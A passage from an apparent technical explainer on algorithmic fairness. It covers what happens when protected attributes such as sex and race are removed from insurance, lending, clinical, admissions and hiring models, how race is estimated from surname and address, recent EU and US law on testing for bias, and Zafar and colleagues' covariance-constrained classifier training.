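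The correlations help to explain why the effect was small. Aseervatham and colleagues define a ratio that compares the gap between men's and women's premiums under the three methods:

(gap after deletion − gap under Pope and Sydnor's method) / (gap with sex − gap under Pope and Sydnor's method).

In a linear model, this ratio is the share of the direct effect of sex that remains after sex is removed. It equals R², as in the example with supervisors' ratings. When Aseervatham and colleagues simulated a feature with a correlation of 0.6 with sex, the ratio was about 0.3, close to the theoretical 0.36. In their real data, the strongest correlation between sex and a main rating factor was 0.31, for engine power among drivers aged 21 to 25. That correlation alone would preserve only about 9% of the effect.

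They also report that deleting sex barely reduced the model's fit, with adjusted R² falling from 0.748 to 0.742, and suggest that other variables may have acted as proxies for sex. The small loss is weak evidence of that, because sex already made little difference to most drivers' premiums. Better evidence is that an insurer could strengthen the proxy effect by letting the weights on engine power and other factors vary with age. The study used prices set before the ban to model what insurers might do, so it does not show what they did afterwards.

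EU guidelines still let insurers use factors correlated with sex if these are "true risk factors in their own right", and engine power plausibly qualifies. But Aseervatham and colleagues point out that the guidelines give no quantitative method, so they don't settle whether an insurer may keep the extra weight that engine power gains when sex is deleted.

The ban may also have encouraged insurers to measure behavior more directly. Oxera argues that insurers had used sex because recording how people drive was too costly or intrusive, and that the ban made it more worthwhile to fit cars with black boxes that record speed, braking and cornering. A careful young man can then get a lower price, and a careful young woman can regain her discount without the insurer considering her sex. If young men keep driving less carefully, they will still pay more on average. British men still paid more on average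 than women for car insurance nearly five years after the ban, although these averages do not separate the effects of differences in driving and cars from those of proxies for sex.

### Mortgages and the difference between flexibility and recovering race

A gap between groups can grow after deletion for reasons other than the model reconstructing the attribute. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) studied this with US mortgage data, predicting default with logistic regression, a traditional statistical model, and with more flexible machine-learning models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning, even when no model had race as an input.

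Fuster and colleagues consider two explanations. The flexible model may combine the permitted features to recover information about race, which is called triangulation. Or it may fit the relationship between those features and default more accurately, which can help one group and hurt another even if race has no effect of its own.

To illustrate the second explanation, suppose that equal numbers of borrowers have low, middle and high incomes, and that 10%, 4% and 1% of them default. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 9.5%, 5% and 0.5%. A flexible model predicts all three rates correctly, which raises the predicted risk of low-income borrowers by half a percentage point and lowers that of middle-income borrowers by a full point. If one racial group has mostly low incomes and another mostly middle incomes, the gap between their average predicted risks widens, even though default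 in this example doesn't depend on race once income is known.

Adding race to the models helps separate the explanations. If a flexible model did better mainly because it recovered race, giving race to the simple model should produce much of the same improvement. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to flexibility instead. When they used their predictions in a simple model of the credit market, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups.

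Pope and Sydnor's method would remove the part due to triangulation but leave the part due to a more accurate fit. Someone who wants equal approval rates would object to both parts, while someone who opposes only the use of race would find little to object to here. The study predicts defaults on loans that lenders had already made and simulates the prices, so it does not measure how any lender's customers fared after the lender changed models.

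### Clinical models with and without race

In medicine, using the attribute often has the opposite effect to the one people worry about in hiring. A higher predicted risk can get a patient extra scans or earlier treatment, so a model that leaves out race may deny care to a higher-risk group. Doctors and lawmakers who want race removed argue that it is a social category and that including it may make it look biological.

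Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, compared models that predict recurrence, using data from 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente Southern California between 2008 and 2013. One model left out race and ethnicity. Another included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The researchers tested each model on patients held out of the fitting. Doctors could use such a model to decide who needs close follow-up, and the researchers treated a predicted three-year risk of recurrence above 5% as a reason for it.

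In the table, a missed recurrence means the cancer returned in a patient whose predicted risk was below 5%. A false alarm means it did not return in a patient whose predicted risk was above 5%.

| Group | Recurrence within three years | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
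| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| All | 11.2% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

Including race raised the predicted risks of the three groups in which cancer returned more often and lowered those of white patients. More minority patients therefore crossed the 5% threshold, so the model missed fewer recurrences among them but raised more false alarms. The overall share of missed recurrences hardly changed, so deleting race mainly changed which groups bore the errors. Based on the error rates and group sizes, the model without race missed roughly 7 recurrences among white patients and 27 among the others, while the model with race missed about 17 and 18.

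Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures. Calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual ones, improved most clearly. The ideal calibration slope is 1. For Black patients, the slope was 1.51 without race and 1.09 with it. The slope of 1.51 means that the model without race overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones.

Some of the other results are less favorable to including race. It made the AUC more equal across groups, but largely by lowering it for Black patients from 0.79 to 0.76, and the AUC did not rise for any other group. The gap in false alarm rates between the groups with the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap in missed recurrences narrowed from 8.9 to 7.6 points, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

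They also calculated net benefit, which credits a model for the recurrences it finds and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. A 5% threshold implies that missing one recurrence is as bad as 19 unnecessary follow-ups, since 0.95/0.05 = 19. By this measure, leaving race out was slightly better overall (65.4% of the maximum possible benefit against 64.6%) and better for white and Black patients, but worse for Hispanic patients and for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. If a missed recurrence is worse than 19 unnecessary follow-ups, the case for including race is stronger for the minority groups. All the patients had insurance and belonged to one health system, and some groups were small.

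*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* describes a similar redistribution. The model helps determine how often women need screening and whether they need additional imaging. Its predictions were well calibrated for every group when race and ethnicity were included, but without them it overestimated risk for some groups and underestimated it for others. The version that included them identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who later developed advanced cancer, and fewer of the Asian and white women who did.

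Including race may also improve a model's predictions when another feature is less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined family history, an important predictor of colorectal cancer that medical records may document less completely for Black patients. Its race-blind model gave family history the same weight for everyone, while its race-adjusted model let both the baseline risk and that weight differ for Black participants. Family history predicted cancer less well for Black participants, and the race-adjusted model improved the predictions for them. Better records of family history would address the cause more directly.

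Deletion did little harm in other clinical models. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* describes a model that predicts large or otherwise worrying growths in the bowel. Its variable-selection procedure did not choose race. When the researchers included race anyway, Black patients' odds of having such growths were only 1.08 times those of white patients (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.54), so removing race would change little. But models fitted separately to Black and white patients shared only two predictors, age and years of smoking. A weight near zero on race therefore doesn't show that one model suits both groups equally well.

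Researchers can sometimes replace race with better information. Khor and colleagues cite cases, including predicting the risk of urinary tract infection in young children, in which other clinical factors replaced race without making predictions less accurate for any subgroup. When no good replacement is available, the effect of removing race depends on how doctors use the estimate. Older equations for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their referral to a specialist or their placement on a transplant list. Removing race ended that adjustment, but Khor and colleagues report that the new estimates understated kidney function to different degrees in Black and white patients and obscured some of the racial difference in the risk of kidney failure.

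### When the target is the proxy

These cases concern a model's inputs, but the outcome it predicts can also be a poor measure of what people care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Deleting more inputs or adding race would not have fixed the problem, because the algorithm already predicted cost accurately and cost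 was a poor measure of need. The remedy was to predict a measure of health instead.

### College admissions without race

The choice of target also matters when interpreting *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines how the US Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions would affect an algorithm used to choose which applications staff at a selective, engineering-focused university read first. Lee and colleagues used 59,833 applications from four years. They trained the model to predict past admissions decisions in the first three years, then used it to rank the 15,540 applicants in the fourth. They then retrained it without the 12 features that recorded race or ethnicity.

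Removing race lowered the share of underrepresented minorities (Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants) in the top fifth of applicants from 53% to 20%. The average test score among those in the top fifth who submitted one rose from the 97.0th percentile to the 97.8th, about the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The university had admitted or waitlisted 47% of the top fifth chosen with race and 49% of the top fifth chosen without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Removing applicants' intended major instead left the minority share almost unchanged, at 52%.

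Lee and colleagues treat the fall as a loss of diversity, but deletion also brought the rankings much closer to parity, which is what independence requires. Underrepresented minorities made up about 16% of the applicants. The published shares imply that the original model put roughly 65% of them in the top fifth, compared with 11% of other applicants. Without race, the rates were about 25% and 19%. The other features evidently preserved little of the large advantage these applicants had in the original model, so deleting race removed most of its effect in this case. Whether that was desirable depends on whether the university was right to consider race.

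The original model reproduced that policy because it was trained to predict past admissions decisions. The second model was trained on the same decisions, which took race into account, but without race as an input. A college that trained its model on decisions made after the ruling might get a different ranking. A model that predicted students' later grades, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' admissions example, would not copy admissions decisions.

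Deletion also made individual rankings less stable. Lee and colleagues trained each version 1,000 times on random resamples of the same applications. For each applicant they computed the probability that two of these models, drawn at random, would agree on whether the applicant belonged in the top fifth:

1 − 2M₀M₁ / (M(M − 1)),

where M is the number of models, M₁ is the number that put the applicant in the top fifth and M₀ is the number that did not. If the models split evenly, the value is about 0.5. If 975 of 1,000 agree, it is 0.95, which the researchers used as their threshold for a consistent result.

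With race included, 69% of applicants had consistent results. Only 9% were consistently in the top fifth, so more than half of the top-fifth places in any one ranking went to people whom another resample might have left out. Without race, 58% had consistent results and 5% were consistently in the top fifth. The average probability of disagreement rose by 39%. It increased for white, Asian, Hispanic and multiracial applicants but fell slightly for Black applicants, because the models without race more consistently left them out of the top fifth.

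A likely reason is that race had clearly separated many applicants in the original model, and removing it left more of them with scores near the cutoff. The added instability is a disadvantage for applicants, but it is not itself a bias against any group. How much it matters also depends on whether being read early improves an applicant's chances. Lee and colleagues assume it does, since the class may be full before staff reach later applications, but they could not measure the effect on admissions.

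### Hiring and job advertisements

Free text can reveal a person's sex in more ways than a car insurer's rating factors can. *Bias in Bios* (2019), by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, introduced a dataset that researchers still use to study this. It contains almost 400,000 short online biographies of people in 28 occupations, such as surgeon, nurse and professor. The task is to predict each person's occupation from the rest of their biography, much as recruiting software might look for suitable candidates.

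De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from their biographies, using either the original text or a version without first names and pronouns. They compared true positive rates, the shares of women and men in each occupation whom the classifier correctly assigned to it. Deletion narrowed the gaps between the sexes but did not close them. Each sex had a lower true positive rate in occupations where it was the minority. Another classifier could still predict sex from the altered biographies with accuracy well above chance. A biography without "she" may still mention a women's college or a professional association for women, and men and women in the same occupation may describe their work differently.

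Such gaps can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose that 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and that a recruiter's classifier finds 60% of the women and 75% of the men. It finds 12 women and 60 men, so women are 20% of the surgeons but only 17% of those the recruiter sees. However, the study measured predictions of people's current occupations, and no employer used them to hire anyone.

Facebook's Lookalike tool took an advertiser's list of people and found other users who resembled them. After a legal settlement in 2019, the company added a version for housing, job and credit advertisements that did not use attributes such as sex and age. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues compared the two versions by supplying lists with a known mix of people and measuring who ended up in the resulting audiences. When a list was skewed by sex or age, the modified tool's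 audience was skewed to a similar degree. Deleting the attributes had almost no effect because the tool could still reproduce the list's imbalance from the remaining data about users. Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to retire the modified tool in a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department.

Removing an item other than race from job applications can increase employers' use of race. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on the initial application form. Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect, varying the applicants' apparent race and whether they had a record. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed and 43% more afterward.

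The lecture slides *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality* describe this as pooling. When employers can't tell who has a criminal record, they treat Black applicants more alike, which hurts those without a record, while applicants with a record get more callbacks. The employers apparently used race, which names on the applications still suggested, as a proxy for the missing information.

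## Obtaining the protected attribute for testing and training

A firm that never asks applicants their sex can't work out what share of female applicants it invites. Almost every method for removing dependence on Z also requires data on Z. An auditor needs Z for a sample of people, to measure a gap or to train the classifier in Feldman and colleagues' test. Pope and Sydnor's method requires Z for everyone in the training data, but not for new applicants. Feldman and colleagues' repair requires it for new applicants too.

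Many organizations don't have data on the protected attribute, and some aren't allowed to ask for it. In the US, Regulation B, which covers credit discrimination, generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex. It makes exceptions for home loans, where lenders have to ask, and for tests that lenders run on themselves.

### Collecting it, leaving it with someone else, or doing without

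Where the law allows it, asking people is the simplest option, but they may not answer. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, note that applicants for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex may not state their sex because they fear discrimination. Missing answers can distort a test. Suppose the firm again invites 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. All the men state their sex, but only 50 women do, and 20 of those 50 are invited. The recorded invitation rate for women is then 40%, which is 80% of the men's rate, so the firm seems to pass the 80%-rule although the true ratio is 60%.

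A firm can also leave the attribute with someone else, such as a regulator. In *Blind Justice* (2018), Kilbertus and colleagues used encryption to train classifiers under a fairness constraint without showing anyone's attribute to the firm or the regulator. In a simpler calculation that illustrates the idea, each applicant splits Z into two random numbers that add up to it, and gives one to the firm and the other to the regulator. Say the firm invites three people whose values of Z are 1, 0 and 1. The firm holds 7, 2 and 5, and the regulator holds −6, −2 and −4. Their totals, 14 and −12, add up to 2, so they learn that two of the three are women. If the applicants choose the numbers properly at random, neither side can tell which two. But if the firm could request totals for any list, it could work out one person's Z by comparing two lists that differ only by that person, so the regulator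 has to limit the requests.

Some methods don't use Z. One kind trains a model to perform as well as possible on the group where it performs worst, and identifies that group from the model's errors. Wang and colleagues warn that this group may consist mostly of misclassified cases and outliers rather than a disadvantaged community. Dwork and colleagues' rule of treating similar people similarly doesn't need Z either. Neither approach tests whether predictions are independent of Z.

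### Estimating race from surname and address

The remaining option is to estimate Z. In the United States the best-known technique is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Census tables give the racial make-up of people with each common surname and of the residents of each small area. BISG combines them with Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(race | area) / P(race).

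The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst computes the right-hand side for each race and rescales the results to add up to 1. The analyst must divide by P(race) because the surname and area tables both already reflect each race's share of the population.

As an invented example, take a population that is 20% Black and 80% white. Half of the people with a certain surname are Black, and so are 40% of the residents of a certain area. For someone with that surname who lives there, the two results are

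Black: 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1, and white: 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375.

The probability that this person is Black is 1/1.375, or about 73%, although neither clue alone puts it above 50%. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where people live, which is only roughly true.

### Independence from an estimate does not give independence from the attribute

In May 2026, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues proved in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that a method can fail if it uses these probabilities to assign each person to the likelier group and then makes the predictions independent of that assignment. They suspect specialists already knew the result but could find no earlier statement of it.

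Their counterexample has 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, each with a score between 0 and 1. In group A, 800 people score below 0.5 and 200 above 0.75. In group B, 600 score between 0.5 and 0.75 and 400 above 0.75. Scores are evenly spread within each range. The best way to guess someone's group from the score alone is to guess A below 0.5 and B above it, which is right for 90% of people.

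Suppose we add 0.3 to the score of everyone guessed to be in A and subtract 0.2 from everyone else's. The predictions for both guessed groups are then evenly spread between 0.3 and 0.8, so they are independent of the guess. We call a prediction low if it is below 0.55.

| Guessed group and prediction | Truly in A | Truly in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed A, low | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Guessed A, high | 400 | 0 | 400 |
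| Guessed B, low | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Guessed B, high | 200 | 400 | 600 |

Half of each guessed group gets a low prediction, but the share is 40% among people who are truly in A and 60% among those truly in B. The gap arises because the guess puts 200 members of A in B, and all of them get high predictions. Predictions that are independent of the guess would also be independent of the true group if, among people with the same guess, predictions were unrelated to the true group. A firm can check this only if it knows the true group for at least some people.

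The adjustment shrinks the average gap between the groups but doesn't make the scores independent of group membership. Members of A scored 0.35 less than members of B on average before the adjustment, and 0.05 more after it. That may be enough for someone who only wants a smaller gap.

A rule designed for the true attribute can also fail when it uses a guessed one. In a second example by Generali Lince and colleagues, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A, and between 0.5 and 1 in group B. When the rule uses the true group, 500 of every 1,000 people in each group get a prediction above 0.625. If the firm instead guesses the group from the score, 250 of every 1,000 people in A and 500 of every 1,000 in B do.

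Their own method uses each person's unrounded probability of belonging to each group. It aims at independence from the true attribute, and it can take a noisy estimate such as BISG's as another feature. But learning the probabilities still requires data that include the true Z.

### When estimates are still useful

Estimates work better for measuring a gap across many people, but the result still depends on an assumption. Suppose a lender doesn't record race. It gets 1,000 applications from an area where 80% of applicants are Black and 20% are white, and approves 34% of them. It gets another 1,000 from an area where the shares are reversed, and approves 46%.

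An analyst can count each applicant as partly Black and partly white, in proportion to the probabilities. The estimated approval rate is then 0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 46% = 36.4% for Black applicants and 43.6% for white applicants, a gap of 7.2 points. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a line relating the approval rate to the probability of being Black. The rate falls by 12 points as the probability rises by 0.6, so the estimated gap between probabilities of 0 and 1 is 20 points.

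The same approval rates for the two areas can be consistent with different racial gaps. If the lender treats everyone in an area alike, the true gap is 7.2 points. If it approves 30% of Black and 50% of white applicants in both areas, the true gap is 20 points. In the second case, the weighted estimate is only 0.36 times the true gap. This factor is the R² for predicting race from area, which also determines how much of a penalty remains after deletion.

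Under suitable conditions, the true value lies between the two estimates. The US tax authority doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used this approach in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023). They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a wide range that shows a large disparity even at its lower end.

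### European law

EU data protection law lists "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and forbids processing them unless a specific exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a firm can test for sex discrimination more easily than for racial discrimination. Estimating ethnicity from names probably doesn't avoid the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that it also covers data that reveal such traits indirectly.

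Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act created an exception for finding and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The exception now also covers organizations that use high-risk systems and those that provide or use other AI systems.

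Processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January to keep this standard, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the final agreement as reinstating it. The organization must also show that it could not detect and correct the bias using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

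The firm also may not let any other party receive or access the sensitive data, which seems to rule out giving the data to an outside auditor. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may therefore have to collect the data again to repeat the test a year later.

The exception covers correction as well as detection, so it plausibly allows a firm to train a model with Z to remove bias. It much less plausibly allows the firm to use Z as an input to every decision. The permission also takes effect well before the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. That duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 4a expressly creates no such duty for anyone else.

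### United States law since April 2025

In the United States, the threat of disparate-impact claims has been a main reason firms test their models. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but agencies have since changed many of their own rules. In December 2025, for instance, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money.

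**Credit.** In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, from Regulation B. The amended regulation states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule also bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which extend credit to disadvantaged groups. A second rule, in May, cut back the data that lenders must report about loans to small businesses, including the detailed categories of race and ethnicity. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

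Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) describes the first, whose plaintiffs include companies that check credit models for bias. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on 21 July 2026. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second lawsuit in October.

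Disparate impact has a firmer legal basis in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

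In June 2026 the Justice Department took a much narrower view of that test. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. In its view, only irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, and HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) points out that employers can still be liable under Title VII and state and local laws. Ogletree, a law firm, reported that the EEOC had not yet issued the final rule rescinding the guidelines but expected to finish in November 2026.

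The federal government will also know less about the race and sex of companies' workers. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end a 1966 requirement that companies report this information (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The law firm Seyfarth had called these reports the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic information on the workforce.

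Testing still matters for claims of intentional discrimination because, as Ogletree notes, several departments' new rules allow statistical disparities as evidence of intent. A firm that finds a large gap and ignores it may therefore be creating evidence against itself.

Some state and city laws require tests directly. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools that compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Under city guidance, auditors may not infer missing attributes. A 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to check whether their algorithms and outside data discriminate unfairly, but it doesn't make them ask customers their race. In 2023, the state's regulator instead proposed tests for life insurers that would estimate race from names and addresses with a version of BISG.

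### Whether a firm may train with the attribute and decide without it

Using Z to make decisions is risky for a US employer. Title VII forbids adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. Inviting the top 40 men and the top 40 women by test score would appear to break that rule, as would Feldman and colleagues' repair of test scores. It is harder to tell whether a model that uses Z only in training would break it.

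Much of the argument is about the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven had given firefighters a promotion exam and then thrown out the results because white candidates had done better. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact case.

Pauline Kim, a law professor, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the first question should be whether a given use of race discriminates against anyone. Building a model involves many choices, including which data to collect and which outcome to predict, and there is no single neutral model that applicants are entitled to. A developer who considers race to remove a bias against Black applicants therefore hasn't necessarily taken anything from white applicants. *Ricci* does not rule this out. The city in that case discarded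 an exam that firefighters had already studied for and taken, and the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

The Office of Legal Counsel reads the case more broadly, arguing that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, training a classifier to equalize selection rates by race would be intentional discrimination even if the classifier had no access to Z when making decisions. But the office relies partly on Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's 2024 refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy. A lower court had upheld that policy, which didn't consider individual applicants' race.

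The purpose of the training may matter more than whether it uses Z. Pope and Sydnor's method, which removes proxy effects and accepts whatever gap remains, is easier to defend under either reading of *Ricci* than a constraint that sets a target for the gap. No court appears to have settled how *Ricci* applies to a trained model.

In European law, by contrast, direct discrimination generally cannot be justified, and it includes decisions based on a criterion that is inseparable from a protected trait, as pregnancy is from sex. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues propose a two-part test for algorithms. The first part, proxy capacity, is whether a feature or combination of features can stand in for the protected attribute closely enough. The second, proxy use, is whether the system relies on it in that role. The two parts resemble the association and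 influence that Yeom and colleagues measure.

Training with Z doesn't by itself satisfy either part, and it can reduce proxy use by lowering the weight on features that encode sex. It can also increase proxy use. A classifier that equalized its invitation rates by awarding points for attending a women's college would rely on a very close proxy for sex, even though Z was never an input.

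## Training a classifier under a covariance constraint

A firm that uses the protected attribute Z in training but not in its decisions needs some way to build independence from Z into training. Zafar and colleagues use a constraint that allows only weights whose scores have little covariance with Z. Within that limit, they choose the weights that best fit past cases.

### Why the p%-rule is hard to optimize directly

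The p%-rule itself would be a simpler constraint, but it is hard to train under because selection rates depend only on which side of the boundary each person falls. The rates jump when somebody crosses the boundary and otherwise stay the same. If a small change in the weights moves nobody across, an algorithm that improves the weights step by step has no information about which direction would help.

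The p%-rule also makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, any blend of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and a solution that is better than all those near it is the best overall. Suppose men's test scores average 6 and women's average 4, and scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If X is the test score, the rule "invite if X + 10 ≥ 0" invites practically everybody and the rule "invite if X − 20 ≥ 0" invites practically nobody, so each rule selects men and women at almost the same rate. The rule halfway between them, "invite if X − 5 ≥ 0", invites 84% of the men and 16% of the women.

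### Decision boundary covariance

Zafar and colleagues therefore constrain the decision boundary covariance instead. With bars for averages, the covariance between Z and the signed distance d is

Cov(Z, d) = E[(Z − z̄)d] − E[Z − z̄] · d̄.

The last term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. For N people in the training data, the estimate is

(1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ).

A linear model uses the score θ·x for d(x), where x includes a constant 1 so that θ can include the intercept. Taking θ outside the sum gives

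θ·s, where s = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) xᵢ.

The vector s lists each feature's covariance with Z. It doesn't depend on the weights θ, so the firm can compute it once before training. The constrained covariance is then linear in θ. This covariance has to stay between −c and c, and because it is linear, both limits are convex constraints. If it were convex but not linear, only the upper limit would be guaranteed to be a convex constraint.

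For example, suppose that half the applicants are women, that men average two points more on a test, and that women average one point more on a work sample. The covariances with Z are ¼ · (−2) = −0.5 and ¼ · 1 = 0.25. A covariance of exactly zero requires −0.5θ₁ + 0.25θ₂ = 0, so the work sample must have twice the weight of the test. If the test were the only feature, its weight would have to be zero. In general, θ must be at right angles to s. Linear methods for erasing an attribute from a representation use the same condition.

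If q is the share of women, the covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the groups' average scores. The same bound on the covariance therefore allows a larger difference when one group is small. A covariance of 0.01 means the averages differ by 0.04 when the groups are the same size, but by about 0.21 when one group is 5% of the data.

The score θ·x is the true distance from the decision boundary multiplied by the length of θ. Halving all the weights therefore halves the covariance without changing any decisions, so a positive bound on the covariance has no fixed meaning. The need to fit the data limits how much the weights can shrink during training, but doesn't remove the problem. In an example from *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), the best solution under Zafar and colleagues' approximation set every weight close to zero, which made the model fair but useless for prediction.

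### The two training problems

The first version fixes the covariance and minimizes the loss L(θ), which measures how badly the classifier fits the training data:

minimize L(θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) θ·xᵢ ≤ c.

For logistic regression, with outcomes written as y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is

L(θ) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ θ·xᵢ)).

Because the problem is convex, a standard solver finds the lowest possible loss for each c. No other weights in the same model can reduce the covariance without raising the loss. This guarantee covers only loss and covariance on the training data, not the accuracy and selection rates that the firm cares about.

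The second version fixes the loss and minimizes the covariance:

minimize |(1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) θ·xᵢ| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*).

Here θ* is the solution without a fairness constraint, and γ = 0.1 would allow the loss to rise by 10%. Zafar and colleagues designed this version for employers who rely on the business necessity defense, who should still cause no more disparate impact than necessary. They suggest γ = 0 to get the most fairness without losing accuracy. Ordinary logistic regression, however, usually has only one set of weights with the lowest loss, in which case γ = 0 returns the original classifier.

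A third problem sets a limit for each person:

minimize |(1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) θ·xᵢ| subject to Lᵢ(θ) ≤ (1 + γᵢ) Lᵢ(θ*) for every i.

If someone's recorded outcome is positive, setting γᵢ = 0 prevents the new classifier from giving that person a lower probability of a positive outcome than the old one did. If the recorded outcome is negative, it prevents that probability from rising. To protect people whom the original classifier selected, whatever their recorded outcome, the firm can instead require their scores to stay positive, as Zafar and colleagues do in their experiments.

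The method also works for curved boundaries. A kernel support vector machine scores a person by similarity to the people in the training data, Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ k(xⱼ, x), where k measures similarity and training chooses the weights α. This score is linear in α, so the same constraint applies. For a trait with several categories, such as race, the firm adds one constraint per category. In a longer 2019 version of the paper, Zafar and colleagues suggest that firms could also add constraints for combinations such as black women, since a classifier may disadvantage black women even if it doesn't disadvantage women overall or black applicants overall.

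### Choosing the bound

Since c has no fixed meaning, a firm can set it relative to the covariance of its unconstrained classifier.

1. Set aside data for validation and testing, then standardize the features so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data. This helps the solver, and it prevents any penalty on large weights from depending on the features' units.
2. Fit the classifier without the constraint, and record its covariance c*, its accuracy and its selection rates.
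3. Refit with c = a·c*, lowering a from 1 to 0 in steps.
4. Compute the p%-rule for each fit on the validation data, and keep the most accurate classifier that passes.
5. Measure that classifier once on the test data.

Step 4 is essential because the constraint doesn't control the p%-rule directly. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the link between lower covariance and a higher p%-rule only in experiments. They say an exact relationship would be hard to derive because it depends on the classifier and the data.

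### The rotation experiment

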